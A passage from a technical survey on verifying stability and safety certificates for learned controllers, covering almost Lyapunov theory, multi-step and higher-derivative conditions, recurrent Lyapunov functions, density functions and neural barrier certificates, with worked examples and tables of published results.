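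The approach also loses its usual advantage in high dimensions, because the share the theorem permits shrinks with each added variable. With the best thresholds in the table, the tester would need about nine billion clean samples for four variables and 10²⁹ for twelve. The tester would still need separate bounds on f, V and the largest value of V̇, since random samples can miss a narrow peak.

### The theory in later work

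The survey by Dawson and colleagues, which Gao co-authored, places almost Lyapunov theory among the probabilistic methods for verifying certificates and cites Chang and Gao as an application. It describes these methods as needing the least computation but giving relatively soft guarantees. However, the theorem itself is deterministic, and probability enters only when someone uses random samples to estimate the volume of Ω.

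The survey calls attempts to apply the theory to learned certificates "preliminary" and says that the connection still has to be formalised. It also notes that all existing applications use the theory only to assess a finished network, not to train one. Its judgement is more cautious than the conclusion Chang and Gao drew from their plots.

The survey suggests that an unverified certificate can also be used by monitoring V̇ while the system runs and switching to a fail-safe mode if the decrease condition fails. This checks only the states the system visits, so it doesn't require covering the state space. But it would also react to violations that the theorem tolerates. In the spiral example, a fast enough monitor would trigger the fail-safe mode in the disc, although the system would have continued to the origin anyway. A slower monitor could miss the rise in V.

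*Safe and Stable Control via Lyapunov-Guided Diffusion Models* applies the theory during training. Its method generates whole trajectories with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step. The method favours trajectories with a low cost and penalises each state where V̇ exceeds −λV, with λ in the role of a. It then retrains V on the resulting trajectories. Because the penalty is soft, some violations can remain, and the paper uses an almost Lyapunov theorem to argue that the system still converges.

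That theorem assumes that Ω has a volume below some ε, but it gives no threshold that ε must meet. It places no restrictions on the motion inside Ω, so it also permits false equilibria. Its conclusion is that

V(x(t)) ≤ e^(−λ₁t) V(x(0)) + Mε^(1/n)

for some positive constants λ₁ and M. Without a value for M, this says very little. On a bounded state space V has a maximum, and M can always be large enough for the last term to exceed it. Consider the version of the spiral example without rotation, where some trajectories get stuck near |x| = 0.8. The inequality can hold there too, if M is at least about 36, although those trajectories never converge. Shrinking the disc would not help, because M would have to grow as ε fell.

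Boffi and colleagues bound the volume of the violating regions, but their bound contains an unspecified constant, so it can't be compared with ε̄. No published paper appears to have calculated ε̄ for a neural network and shown that all the network's violations are below it.

Other work limits where the violations can occur. *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, a 2022 paper on learning both the dynamics and V, proves that if the system has a Lyapunov function, some network meets the conditions everywhere except in a neighbourhood of the origin, which can have an arbitrarily small volume. Because violations can occur only in that neighbourhood, an ordinary Lyapunov argument shows that trajectories reach a small set around the origin.

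*Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) goes further by proving that, under its assumptions about f near the origin, there are networks with strict decrease outside a neighbourhood of the origin, which it handles separately. The certified regions of these networks can come as close as desired to the full region of attraction. For such systems, violations are avoidable and result from a failure of training. *Hyperlyve* also makes no allowance for small violations.

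## What other conditions let the function rise for a while?

A tester can replace the decrease condition with a weaker one that V meets at every state, instead of proving that violations of the original condition are small. V may then rise for a while without violating the weaker condition.

### Looking several steps ahead

The discrete-time system that moves (x₁, x₂) to (2x₂, 0.1x₁) converges to the origin, although V = x₁² + x₂² can rise for a step. From (0, 1) the state goes to (2, 0) and then to (0, 0.2), so V goes from 1 to 4 to 0.04. V rises on the first step from about two thirds of the plane. The system still converges because any two steps multiply the state by 0.2, which divides V by 25.

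Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, use a weighted version of this idea. If x₁, …, x_M now stand for the next M states after x, they require

(1/M) Σ σᵢ(x) V(xᵢ) < V(x),

where the weights σᵢ are never negative and average at least 1. If the weighted average is below V(x), at least one of the V(xᵢ) must be too. The argument then restarts from that state. In practice they require the average to be at most (1 − ᾱ)V(x) for some small positive ᾱ, so after j restarts V is at most (1 − ᾱ)ʲ times its starting value. At most M steps separate one restart from the next, so the states in between also approach the origin.

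With weights of 0.4 and 1.6, the average in the example is 0.034x₁² + 0.832x₂², which is below V everywhere except at the origin.

If the weights are constant, a weighted version of the sum that Bobiti and Lazar use is an ordinary Lyapunov function:

W(x) = w₀V(x) + w₁V(x₁) + … + w_{M−1}V(x_{M−1}), with wᵢ = (σᵢ₊₁ + … + σ_M)/M.

The change in W over one step is at most the weighted average minus V(x), which is negative. In the example, W is 1.008x₁² + 4.2x₂², which falls from 4.2 to 4.032 to 0.168 along the trajectory above. The multi-step condition therefore lets us use a simpler V in place of a more complicated function. Chen and colleagues search for the more complicated function directly, as a quadratic in the current state and the next k states.

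Long and colleagues give a different formula for W, with weights 1, β, β² and so on, but it can fail because their proof drops some positive terms. In the example, the formula requires β to be below 0.2, and W then rises from less than 1.8 at (0, 1) to more than 4 one step later. Their stability theorem does not rely on this formula.

Under the multi-step condition, a trajectory that starts in a sublevel set of V may leave it, so the tester must also check that the intermediate states stay in the region where the condition holds or the model is valid.

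### Policies from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually produces a controller and a value function, which estimates the total future cost from each state. This makes the value function a natural candidate for V. But training normally discounts later costs, and a discounted value function may rise along a trajectory that converges. Long and colleagues add a trained correction to the value function and use a second network to choose the weights σᵢ at each state.

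They tested this on two simulated tasks. In the first, a pendulum with a weak motor has to swing back and forth to reach the top, and they looked 15 steps ahead. In the second, a cart has to swing up a pole, and they looked 20 steps ahead. The condition held at all 10,000 random test states for pendulum controllers from three learning algorithms, and at all 1,000,000 for cart controllers from two. They describe these controllers as certified, but with independent samples, the tests establish only that, at 95% confidence, violations cover at most 0.03% of the sampled region for the pendulum and 0.0003% for the cart. The sampled regions also exclude a ball around the target, with radius 0.05 for the pendulum and 0.5 for the cart.

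For three other systems, they trained small controllers together with V, then fixed the weights and proved the condition with α,β-CROWN. The proofs use a horizon of at most three steps.

| System | State variables | Certified volume, 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | Share of the tested box, 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 42.87 | 76.68 | 89.59 | 16% |
| Path tracking | 2 | 21.81 | 23.42 | 23.93 | 66% |
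| 2D quadrotor | 6 | 103.26 | 109.45 | 113.53 | 4% |

The certified region more than doubled for the pendulum and grew by about 10% for the other two. Each horizon had its own training run, so some of the difference may come from the controllers. The proofs took longer with more steps, because the verifier has to bound V after the state passes through the controller and the dynamics several times.

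Their linear example is weaker evidence for the multi-step condition, because x² is already an ordinary Lyapunov function for any stable linear system with one variable. The system is x⁺ = 2x + u, where x⁺ is the next state, and the optimal controller stabilises it if the discount factor is above 1/3. An earlier matrix test proves this only above 0.809, while the two-step version proves it above 0.623. The gap comes from the matrix test, which does not use the controller's exact gain.

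### Higher derivatives

In continuous time, higher derivatives of V along the motion can take the place of future steps. Liu and Liberzon trace this approach to a 1969 paper by Butz, and they also cite work by Ahmadi and Parrilo (2008) on non-monotonic functions in discrete time. A typical condition is

V̇ + τ₁V̈ + τ₂V⁽³⁾ < 0

at every state except the origin, with positive constants τ₁ and τ₂. V̇ may be positive, but the higher derivatives must then be negative enough to stop the rise.

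This condition implies stability because W = V + τ₁V̇ + τ₂V̈ is an ordinary Lyapunov function, provided that trajectories stay where the condition holds. The condition means that W falls along every trajectory, so we only need to show that W is positive away from the origin. Suppose W were zero or negative at some state other than the origin. It would then drop below some negative number −m and stay there. Since V is never negative, τ₁V̇ + τ₂V̈ would also stay below −m. Integrating once shows that V̇ would tend to −∞, so V would eventually become negative, which is a contradiction.

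The condition needs the third derivative to let V rise. If V̇ + τ₁V̈ < 0, then e^(t/τ₁)V̇ falls along every trajectory. If V̇ were ever positive, it would have been exponentially larger in the past, so V would have been negative at some earlier time, which contradicts V ≥ 0. The two-derivative condition therefore implies V̇ < 0.

Consider the linear system

ẋ₁ = 2x₂ and ẋ₂ = −x₁ − x₂,

with V = x₁² + x₂². The derivatives are

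- V̇ = 2x₁x₂ − 2x₂²
- V̈ = −2x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + 8x₂²
- V⁽³⁾ = −2x₁² − 26x₁x₂ − 12x₂²

V rises on a quarter of the plane, where x₂/x₁ is between 0 and 1. But with τ₁ = 0.3 and τ₂ = 0.1, the combination is exactly −0.8V, which proves convergence.

A tester has to check this inequality over the whole region, just like the original one. It is harder to bound for a neural network because V⁽³⁾ contains third derivatives of V and second derivatives of f. The inequality also requires a smooth system. In the spiral example, λ has a kink at the centre of the disc, so V̈ does not exist there.

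### Returning below the starting value

Siegelmann, Paganini and Mallada (2026), in *Stability Analysis and Data-driven Verification via Recurrent Lyapunov Functions*, use a condition without derivatives of V. They choose a closed and bounded region S and a time limit τ. From every state x in S other than the origin, the trajectory must be in S at some time s ≤ τ with

V(x(s)) < V(x).

V may rise before then, and the trajectory may even leave S. To prove exponential convergence at rate α, they require that e^(αs)V(x(s)) ≤ V(x) and that V lie between two positive multiples of |x|.

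Each return starts a new search for a lower value, so V keeps falling from one return to the next. The time limit also restricts how far the trajectory can stray in between. From a set where the speed is at most F, it can move away by at most

F(e^(Lτ) − 1)/L,

where nearby trajectories separate no faster than e^(Lt). The speed tends to zero at the origin, so these excursions shrink as the trajectory gets closer.

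The linear system above meets this condition with V = |x|. In about 2.37 units of time, every state x makes half a turn and reaches −0.305x. More generally, Siegelmann and colleagues prove that if a system converges exponentially at rate λ on the region, any norm meets the condition for every α below λ, with a long enough τ. The tester can therefore use V = |x| instead of training a network, but has to simulate trajectories.

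### The cell test and the layered grid

One simulation can prove the condition for a whole ball of starting states. If a state y is within r of x, its trajectory stays within re^(Lt) of the one from x, and |y| is at least |x| − r. The ball passes if, at some time t ≤ τ,

e^(αt)(|x(t)| + re^(Lt)) ≤ |x| − r

and the ball of radius re^(Lt) around x(t) lies inside S. This is the Lipschitz grid argument applied to trajectories instead of V̇. In the linear system L is about 0.21, so for a very small α a ball can pass with a radius of about a quarter of its distance from the origin.

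The permitted radius shrinks towards the origin, so Siegelmann and colleagues use a layered grid. They leave out a small cube around the origin and surround it with 3ᵈ − 1 cubes of the same size, where d is the number of state variables. All of these cubes together form one three times as wide, which they surround in the same way with larger cubes. If a cube fails, they can split it into 3ᵈ smaller ones and test those.

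For the linear system, with an excluded radius of 0.01 and an outer half-width of 0.7, the grid starts with five layers and 40 cells. Three rounds of splitting in every layer are enough to certify α = 0.25, half the true rate. The resulting grid has fewer than 30,000 cells, while a uniform grid with cells as small as the innermost ones would have about seven million.

Siegelmann and colleagues prove that the number of simulations grows only logarithmically with the ratio of the outer radius to the excluded radius. But their bound is still about nine million simulations for this example, because it has a large constant. That constant grows exponentially with d and steeply as α approaches the true rate.

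Because the test leaves out a ball around the origin, it proves only practical stability. The final neighbourhood is larger than the ball, since trajectories can leave the ball between returns. In the linear example, with an excluded radius of 0.01, the test guarantees only that trajectories end up within about 0.08 of the origin.

### Results for recurrent functions

The first algorithm looks for the highest rate α that holds on a given box. It computes the best rate for each cell and compares it with the rate for the cell's centre alone, which shows how much splitting the cell could raise the rate. It then splits the worst cells until the gap is small.

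Siegelmann and colleagues compared it with SOSTOOLS, a program that searches for polynomial Lyapunov functions by convex optimisation. The two-variable test system adds random quadratic terms to the linear system above, and the three-variable one is built the same way. The excluded radius and the box are the same as in the linear example.

| State variables | Strength of the quadratic terms | Rate, recurrent | Rate, SOSTOOLS | Time, recurrent | Time, SOSTOOLS |
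|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.422 | 0.360 | 8.3 s | 1.0 s |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.442 | 0.247 | 37.9 s | 1.1 s |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.336 | 0.223 | 102.6 s | 0.9 s |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.613 | 0.309 | 49.5 s | 54.9 s |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.485 | 0.341 | 88.4 s | 276.1 s |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.289 | 0.213 | 130.8 s | 632.6 s |

The recurrent method certified a higher rate in all six cases. It was much slower with two variables but faster with three.

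The second algorithm fixes α and looks for a large region where the condition holds. Siegelmann and colleagues used it on three coupled oscillators, described by two phase differences, with α = 1, τ = 1.25 and up to six rounds of splitting. L is about 13.3, so e^(Lt) reaches about 17 million by t = τ, and in practice a cell has to pass much earlier. They also ran the algorithm on systems with up to six state variables, and with six, splitting one cell produces 729 new ones.

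This algorithm first tests cells without requiring that trajectories return to the region, then makes a second pass to remove cells that fail this requirement. One such pass may not be enough, because it may keep a cell whose trajectories return to another cell that it later removes. A tester would have to repeat the pass until it removes nothing. The cell test also does not account for numerical simulation error, which a fully rigorous proof would have to include.

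### Limiting the time in the violation set

Liu and Liberzon's theorem for systems with inputs keeps the violation set Ω but limits how long a trajectory can stay there, not its volume. Let V′(x) be the highest V̇ that any permitted input can cause at x. Outside Ω, V′ is at most −aV. Inside Ω, V′ changes along trajectories at a rate of at most cV. With q = a/√c below 1, the system converges exponentially for all permitted inputs if every visit to Ω is shorter than both π/(2√c) and

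(1/√c)·[ln((1 + q)/(1 − q)) + 2 arctan q].

The two terms in the brackets come from the start and the end of a visit to Ω. V is falling when the trajectory enters Ω, and its slope can rise only at a limited rate, so V stays below its entry value for at least the time given by the logarithm. V is also falling at the exit, so by the same reasoning it was above its exit value throughout the final period given by the arctangent. If the visit is shorter than the two periods combined, they overlap, and during the overlap V is below its entry value but above its exit value. The exit value is therefore lower than the entry value.

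In the spiral example, with a = 2, c is about 370 and the time limit is 0.0216. A trajectory takes at most 0.0125 to cross the disc, so the theorem applies. It would still apply if λ fell to −0.7 at the centre, whereas the volume-based theorem already fails at −0.02. But the crossing time depends on the disc's position and the rotation speed, which a volume bound does not provide. Liu and Liberzon note that there is no systematic way to bound the time in Ω. It is easy to bound in some cases, such as when the set is narrow in one direction and trajectories have a minimum speed in that direction.

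Their own example has a disc of radius 0.1 and inputs of size up to 0.1|x|. They bound the crossing time by 0.125, below the limit of 0.131, by assuming that the state always rotates at 2 radians per unit of time. But an input can slow the rotation to 1.9, which raises the bound to 0.132, slightly above the limit. Replacing 0.1 with 0.09 in both the input limit and the system fixes this. Without inputs, the example meets the limit by a wider margin.

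### Density functions

Rantzer (2001), in *A dual to Lyapunov's stability theorem*, replaces V with a density ρ that is non-negative and smooth except at the origin. The condition is

∇·(fρ) > 0 at almost all states,

meaning that exceptions have zero volume. Also, ρ|f|/|x| must have a finite integral over all states with |x| ≥ 1. Then almost all starting states lead to the origin.

One can picture ρ as the steady density of a substance that the motion carries along while more of it appears everywhere. Consider the set of starting states whose trajectories keep returning to distances greater than some r. The motion carries this set onto itself, so the amount of substance inside cannot change. But the condition makes the amount grow in any such set with positive volume, so the set must have zero volume. Rantzer's full proof also handles the case where the amount might be infinite.

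His third example is

ẋ₁ = −2x₁ + x₁² − x₂² and ẋ₂ = −2x₂ + 2x₁x₂.

With ρ = 1/|x|⁴, ∇·(fρ) is 4/|x|⁴, so the condition holds. Every trajectory converges except those that start with x₁ ≥ 2 and x₂ = 0. But if V = |x|², then V̇ = 2(x₁ − 2)|x|², so V rises wherever x₁ > 2.

The circular groove described earlier is the opposite case. There V̇ is negative everywhere except on a circle, which has zero area, but no trajectory that starts outside the circle reaches the origin. So a decrease condition that holds at almost all states doesn't imply convergence from almost all starting states, and the converse isn't true either.

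Rantzer's theorem also puts no limit on how far a trajectory goes before it converges. In his example, a trajectory from (3, 0.01) reaches a distance of 300 from the origin in about 0.55 time units, then returns and converges. If a controller is valid only in a bounded region, such an excursion could make the guarantee useless.

A finite sample proves neither the density condition nor V̇ < 0. To prove the density condition, the tester also has to bound the derivatives of f and check the behaviour of ρ far from the origin. In *A converse theorem for density functions* (2002), Rantzer proves that a density function exists whenever a system has this almost global form of stability. *On the almost global stability of invariant sets* gives a discrete-time version that doesn't require a bounded state space.

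For some systems, convergence from almost all states is the most a continuous controller can achieve. *Combination of Lyapunov Functions and Density Functions for Stability of Rotational Motion* (Vasconcelos, Rantzer and colleagues, 2009) studies one such system, the orientation of a rigid body, where the shape of the state space means that some trajectories always fail to converge. The paper's program estimates the orientation from noisy sensors. If the largest noise is numerically equal to the program's correction gain, the paper proves with a Lyapunov function that any error below 150 degrees shrinks to at most 30 degrees. For larger errors, it uses a density function to prove that almost all trajectories reach an error of 90 degrees or less. Almost every trajectory therefore enters the region that the Lyapunov function covers and ends up within 30 degrees of the true orientation.

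## Are small violations harmless for a barrier function?

A trajectory can briefly move away from the equilibrium and still converge later, but it fails if it enters an unsafe state even briefly. *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Lyapunov-Barrier Functions with a Zubov PDE Formulation* (Meng and Liu, 2025) therefore defines two separate requirements: trajectories from the starting states must converge, and they must never enter the unsafe set.

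Either requirement can hold without the other. In the version of the spiral example without rotation, some trajectories get stuck near |x| = 0.8 and never converge, but every trajectory that starts in the set V ≤ 0.7 stays there. In the original version, every trajectory converges, but some that start in the set V ≤ 0.64 leave it before converging.

### The sign of ḣ on the boundary

A trajectory can leave the set h ≤ 0 only through its boundary, where h = 0. If h is smooth and its gradient is never zero on the boundary, the set is invariant exactly when ḣ ≤ 0 at every boundary state. Ren, Xue and colleagues state this rule, with the opposite sign convention, in the extended version of *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025).

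The gradient condition is necessary. Suppose a state on a line moves at ẋ = 1, and let h = x³. At the boundary, x = 0, both the gradient and ḣ are zero, so the inequality holds there, but the state still leaves the set.

The rule places no restriction on ḣ inside the set, so the location of a violation matters more than its volume. In the spiral example, the growth set has an area of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ whichever level of V the tester chooses as the boundary. If h = V − 0.7, the boundary is a circle that misses the disc, ḣ is −1.4 everywhere on that circle, and the set is invariant. It would remain invariant even if the growth set were a thousand times larger, as long as the growth set stayed away from the boundary.

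The usual barrier condition, ḣ ≤ −γh, also covers the inside of the set, where it can fail without making the system unsafe. At the centre of the disc, h = V − 0.7 is −0.06 and rises at a rate of 0.0128. The condition fails there with γ = 0.1, which permits a rate of only 0.006, and holds with γ = 0.3, which permits 0.018, although the trajectories are the same in both cases. More generally, if the set is closed and bounded and ḣ ≤ 0 on its boundary, some increasing function α satisfies ḣ ≤ −α(h) throughout the set, because the largest ḣ in a thin layer inside the boundary tends to zero or below as the layer gets thinner.

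Interior violations matter more when a controller uses the barrier condition to choose its inputs. Such a controller, called a safety filter, changes a proposed input only as much as needed to satisfy the condition. If no permitted input satisfies it at some state, the filter cannot return a valid input there, even if the state is far from the boundary. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) checks the condition over the whole safe set by dividing the state space into simplices and computing linear bounds on the network, its gradient and the dynamics in each one.

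### A violation on the boundary

With h = V − 0.64, the boundary passes through the centre of the disc. V rises on an arc of the boundary about 0.0002 long, or 1/25,000 of the circle, so the set is not invariant.

The state crosses the arc at a speed of 1.6. If it starts at the centre of the disc, V rises by about 4 × 10⁻⁷ before falling. The worst starting point is the end of the arc where trajectories enter the growth set. From there, V rises by about 8 × 10⁻⁷, and the state is back inside the boundary after about 0.0002 units of time. It gets at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ outside the boundary, or half a micrometre if distances are in metres.

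If every state with V > 0.64 is unsafe, these trajectories fail, however small the overshoot. But if the unsafe states begin at V = 0.641, every trajectory that starts with V ≤ 0.64 is safe.

The tester can also move the boundary to a different level of V. The boundary circle crosses the growth set only at levels within 0.00016 of 0.64, which make up about 0.06% of the levels on the ring. The set V ≤ 0.6402, for example, is invariant.

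### How large must the gap be?

To derive a general buffer, let b be the largest value of ḣ in the region near the boundary where h can rise, and let T be the longest time a trajectory can stay there on one visit. A visit raises h by at most bT. A trajectory that starts with h ≤ 0 therefore never exceeds

h = bT,

provided that h falls back to zero or below before the next visit. Otherwise the gains can add up, and k visits may need a buffer of kbT.

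In the spiral example, b is 0.0128 and T is about 0.000124, so the buffer is 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. This is twice the true overshoot, because ḣ reaches b only at the centre. Repeated visits are not a problem, even if the circle has many such discs, because V falls by about 0.004 between the trajectory's exit from the growth set and its exit from the disc. That is about 5,000 times V's gain, so the trajectory misses the next growth set, passing well to the inside of it.

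A tester who knows less about the violation needs a larger gap.

| What the tester uses | Bound on the rise of V above 0.64 |
|---|---|
| Exact motion through the disc | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Largest V̇ and longest visit | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Highest V in the growth set | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Almost Lyapunov theorem (volume of the disc and bounds on f and V) | 6.9 × 10⁻⁴ |

The third bound requires no information about time, so it still holds if a trajectory can stop. In the version without rotation, states in the growth set get stuck at its edge, so T is infinite, but V never exceeds 0.64016.

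### Buffers in discrete time

Multi-step barrier conditions build such a buffer into the certificate. Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, use a function h, a number of steps k and an allowance ε. They require that

- h ≤ 0 at every starting state;
- h > (k − 1)ε at every unsafe state;
- h rises by at most ε in one step, from any state where h ≤ (k − 1)ε;
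- after k steps, h is no higher than it was at the start, from any state where h ≤ 0.

Along a trajectory that starts with h ≤ 0, h can rise by at most ε on each of the next k − 1 steps. By step k, h is at or below 0 again, and the same argument applies from there. The buffer (k − 1)ε corresponds to bT in continuous time. When k = 1, the buffer is zero and the conditions reduce to the ordinary barrier conditions.

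The discrete-time system from the previous section, which moves (x₁, x₂) to (2x₂, 0.1x₁), shows how large the buffer can be. Take V = x₁² + x₂² and h = V − 1. From a state with V ≤ 1, V can reach 4 after one step but is back below 1 after the second. For k = 2, Wooding and colleagues require the one-step limit only where h ≤ 0, so ε = 3 works, and the unsafe states must have V above 4. A smaller buffer would not work, because V reaches 4 from (0, 1).

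Wooding and colleagues train h as a network, check it with a solver, and add any counterexamples to the training set. They don't know the system's coefficients, but they assume they have a list of every type of term in its equations. A single noise-free trajectory then determines the one-step motion exactly, if it is varied enough, so their proof depends on a complete list and noise-free data. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) proves that a system is robustly safe if and only if it has a multi-step certificate of this general kind, but the proof does not guarantee that a given network can represent one.

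With random noise, a buffer can limit the probability of failure. *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti, 2022) uses a non-negative function B that is at least 1 on unsafe states and at most p₀ on starting states. Its expected value may rise by at most β per step. The probability of reaching an unsafe state within H steps is then at most p₀ + βH. For p₀ = 0.01, β = 0.0005 and 100 steps, the bound is 6%. B doesn't have to decrease after a few steps, so the allowed increases add up over the whole run. For a vehicle model, a network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons certified a safety probability of at least 87%, while a polynomial method gave 0% or failed to finish. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) applies multi-step conditions to systems with noise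 and allows a proof to combine several functions.

### Sampling the boundary

A uniform grid is a poor test of a boundary because few or none of its points lie on the boundary. The 100 × 100 grid of cell centres, which missed the flaw, has no point on the circle V = 0.64, although the circle passes through about 300 of the grid's 10,000 cells.

A tester can find boundary states by bisection. They choose one state inside the set and one outside, test the midpoint of the segment between them, and keep the half where h has opposite signs at the two ends. Twenty rounds shrink the segment by a factor of about a million.

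In the spiral example, a state drawn uniformly from the circle V = 0.64 is about 2,000 times as likely to be in the growth set as one drawn uniformly from the ring. About 25,400 evenly spaced points on the circle are certain to hit it, while a square grid would need some 200 million. (States found by bisecting random segments may be unevenly distributed, so these figures need not apply to them.)

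A Lipschitz proof is also much easier on the boundary. On the circle V = 0.7, ḣ is −1.4. With α = 186, every boundary state must be within 0.0075 of a sample, which takes about 350 points. Checking these points proves that the set V ≤ 0.7 is invariant. V still rises at some states inside the set, so no grid could prove the decrease condition for the whole ring.

The saving is smaller in high dimensions, where a larger share of the set is close to its boundary. If a safe set is a cube 50 cells wide, its outermost layer contains about 8% of its cells with two state variables. With nine, it contains about 31%, or 6 × 10¹⁴ cells.

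### Verifying and refuting ReLU barriers

The boundary of a ReLU network's safe set has corners, where the gradient of h does not exist. Some earlier verifiers defined the slope of a ReLU neuron as 0 or 1 at its kink and then applied the rule for smooth functions. Ren and colleagues point out that this rule doesn't cover corners, and prove an exact condition for piecewise linear functions.

In each linear region, h has the form w · x + b. The set h ≤ 0 is invariant exactly when w · f(x) ≤ 0 at every boundary state of every region that contains a full piece of the boundary. Regions that touch the boundary only at a corner or an edge need no check. If the safe set is a square, this means checking each side, including its ends. The inequalities for both adjoining sides apply at a corner, so it needs no separate test. An earlier exact method also checked every combination of regions that meet,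 up to 2ⁿ − 1 combinations for n regions.

Ren and colleagues' program finds one boundary region by bisection, then follows the boundary from region to region, using linear programs to find which sides of each region it crosses. In each region, an optimiser searches for a boundary state where w · f is positive. Any such state refutes the certificate. For a linear system, finding none proves that none exists in that region, but for a nonlinear system the solver dReal has to confirm the result.

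The program also checks the starting and unsafe sets on the boundary. A connected set of starting states is inside the safe set if it does not meet the boundary and at least one of its states is inside. The same argument shows that the unsafe set is outside.

This search assumes that the boundary is connected. If the safe set surrounds an obstacle, its boundary has an outer and an inner part, and a search that starts on one never reaches the other. A tester would have to run the search separately on each part.

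Ren and colleagues tested 24 trained certificates on four systems.

| System | State variables | Hidden neurons | Verified | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch3, nonlinear | 2 | 32 to 192 | 5 | 2 |
| Complex, nonlinear | 3 | 32 to 192 | 5 | 1 |
| Linear4d, linear | 4 | 16 to 48 | 5 | 2 |
| Decay, nonlinear | 6 | 16 to 24 | 2 | 2 |

The earlier method verified only the five valid Arch3 certificates, and even those results depended on its optimiser having found the true optimum. It was inconclusive on the other 19, of which 12 were valid and seven were not, so its failure to verify a certificate was little evidence that the certificate was invalid.

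Seven of the 24 certificates were refuted, so invalid certificates are common enough to matter, at least in this collection. All four systems could still be safe, because a trajectory might leave the certified set slightly and then return, as in the spiral example. To find out, a tester would have to bound the overshoot and compare it with the distance to the unsafe set.

Following the boundary still becomes slow as networks grow. For Linear4d, going from 16 to 48 neurons in a single layer multiplied the running time by about 1,000. For Decay, going from two layers of 8 neurons to two layers of 12 multiplied it by about 90.

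### Removing violations during training

In an earlier approach, Wang, Knoedler and colleagues (2024) used the verifier to guide training. In *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions*, they trained a tanh network with 36 neurons for an inverted pendulum with limited torque. Every 20 rounds of training, a branch-and-bound verifier checked the network and added to the training data the centres of the smallest boxes that still failed.

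Violations still appeared on a denser test set after 200 rounds on a fixed set of 100,000 samples. With the added data, the verifier proved the condition after 240 rounds. Wang and colleagues also evaluated each method's result on a million-point grid.

| Method | Points that violate the condition | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Value function computed on a grid, spacing 0.2 | 1.9% | 5 s |
| Value function computed on a grid, spacing 0.05 | 0.0064% | 104 s |
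| Method of Dawson, Qin and colleagues, no verifier | 0.0013% | 585 s |
| Training with a satisfiability solver, stopped after 100 rounds | 0.77% | 5,312 s |
| Training with branch and bound | 0 | 1,214 s |

The solver-based loop did badly partly because it found only a few counterexamples per round and took 1.34 seconds to find each one, compared with 0.004 seconds for branch and bound.

The method of Dawson, Qin and colleagues leaves violations at 13 grid points in a million. That rate is not enough to tell whether the pendulum is safe, because the grid covers the whole state space. The 13 points could be deep inside the safe set, where they would not affect invariance, or on its boundary, where one could be enough to break it. Wang and colleagues add that nobody had studied how such sparse violations grow as systems become more complex.

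They also used a larger network as a safety filter for a simulated robot that was learning to reach a goal among obstacles. The robot collided several times when trained without the filter and never when trained with it, but the filtered robot ended up with a lower average reward. The filter's guarantee assumes that the controller updates its input continuously. But a digital controller holds each input for a short time, during which h can become positive, so even a fully verified barrier needs some distance between its boundary and the unsafe set.
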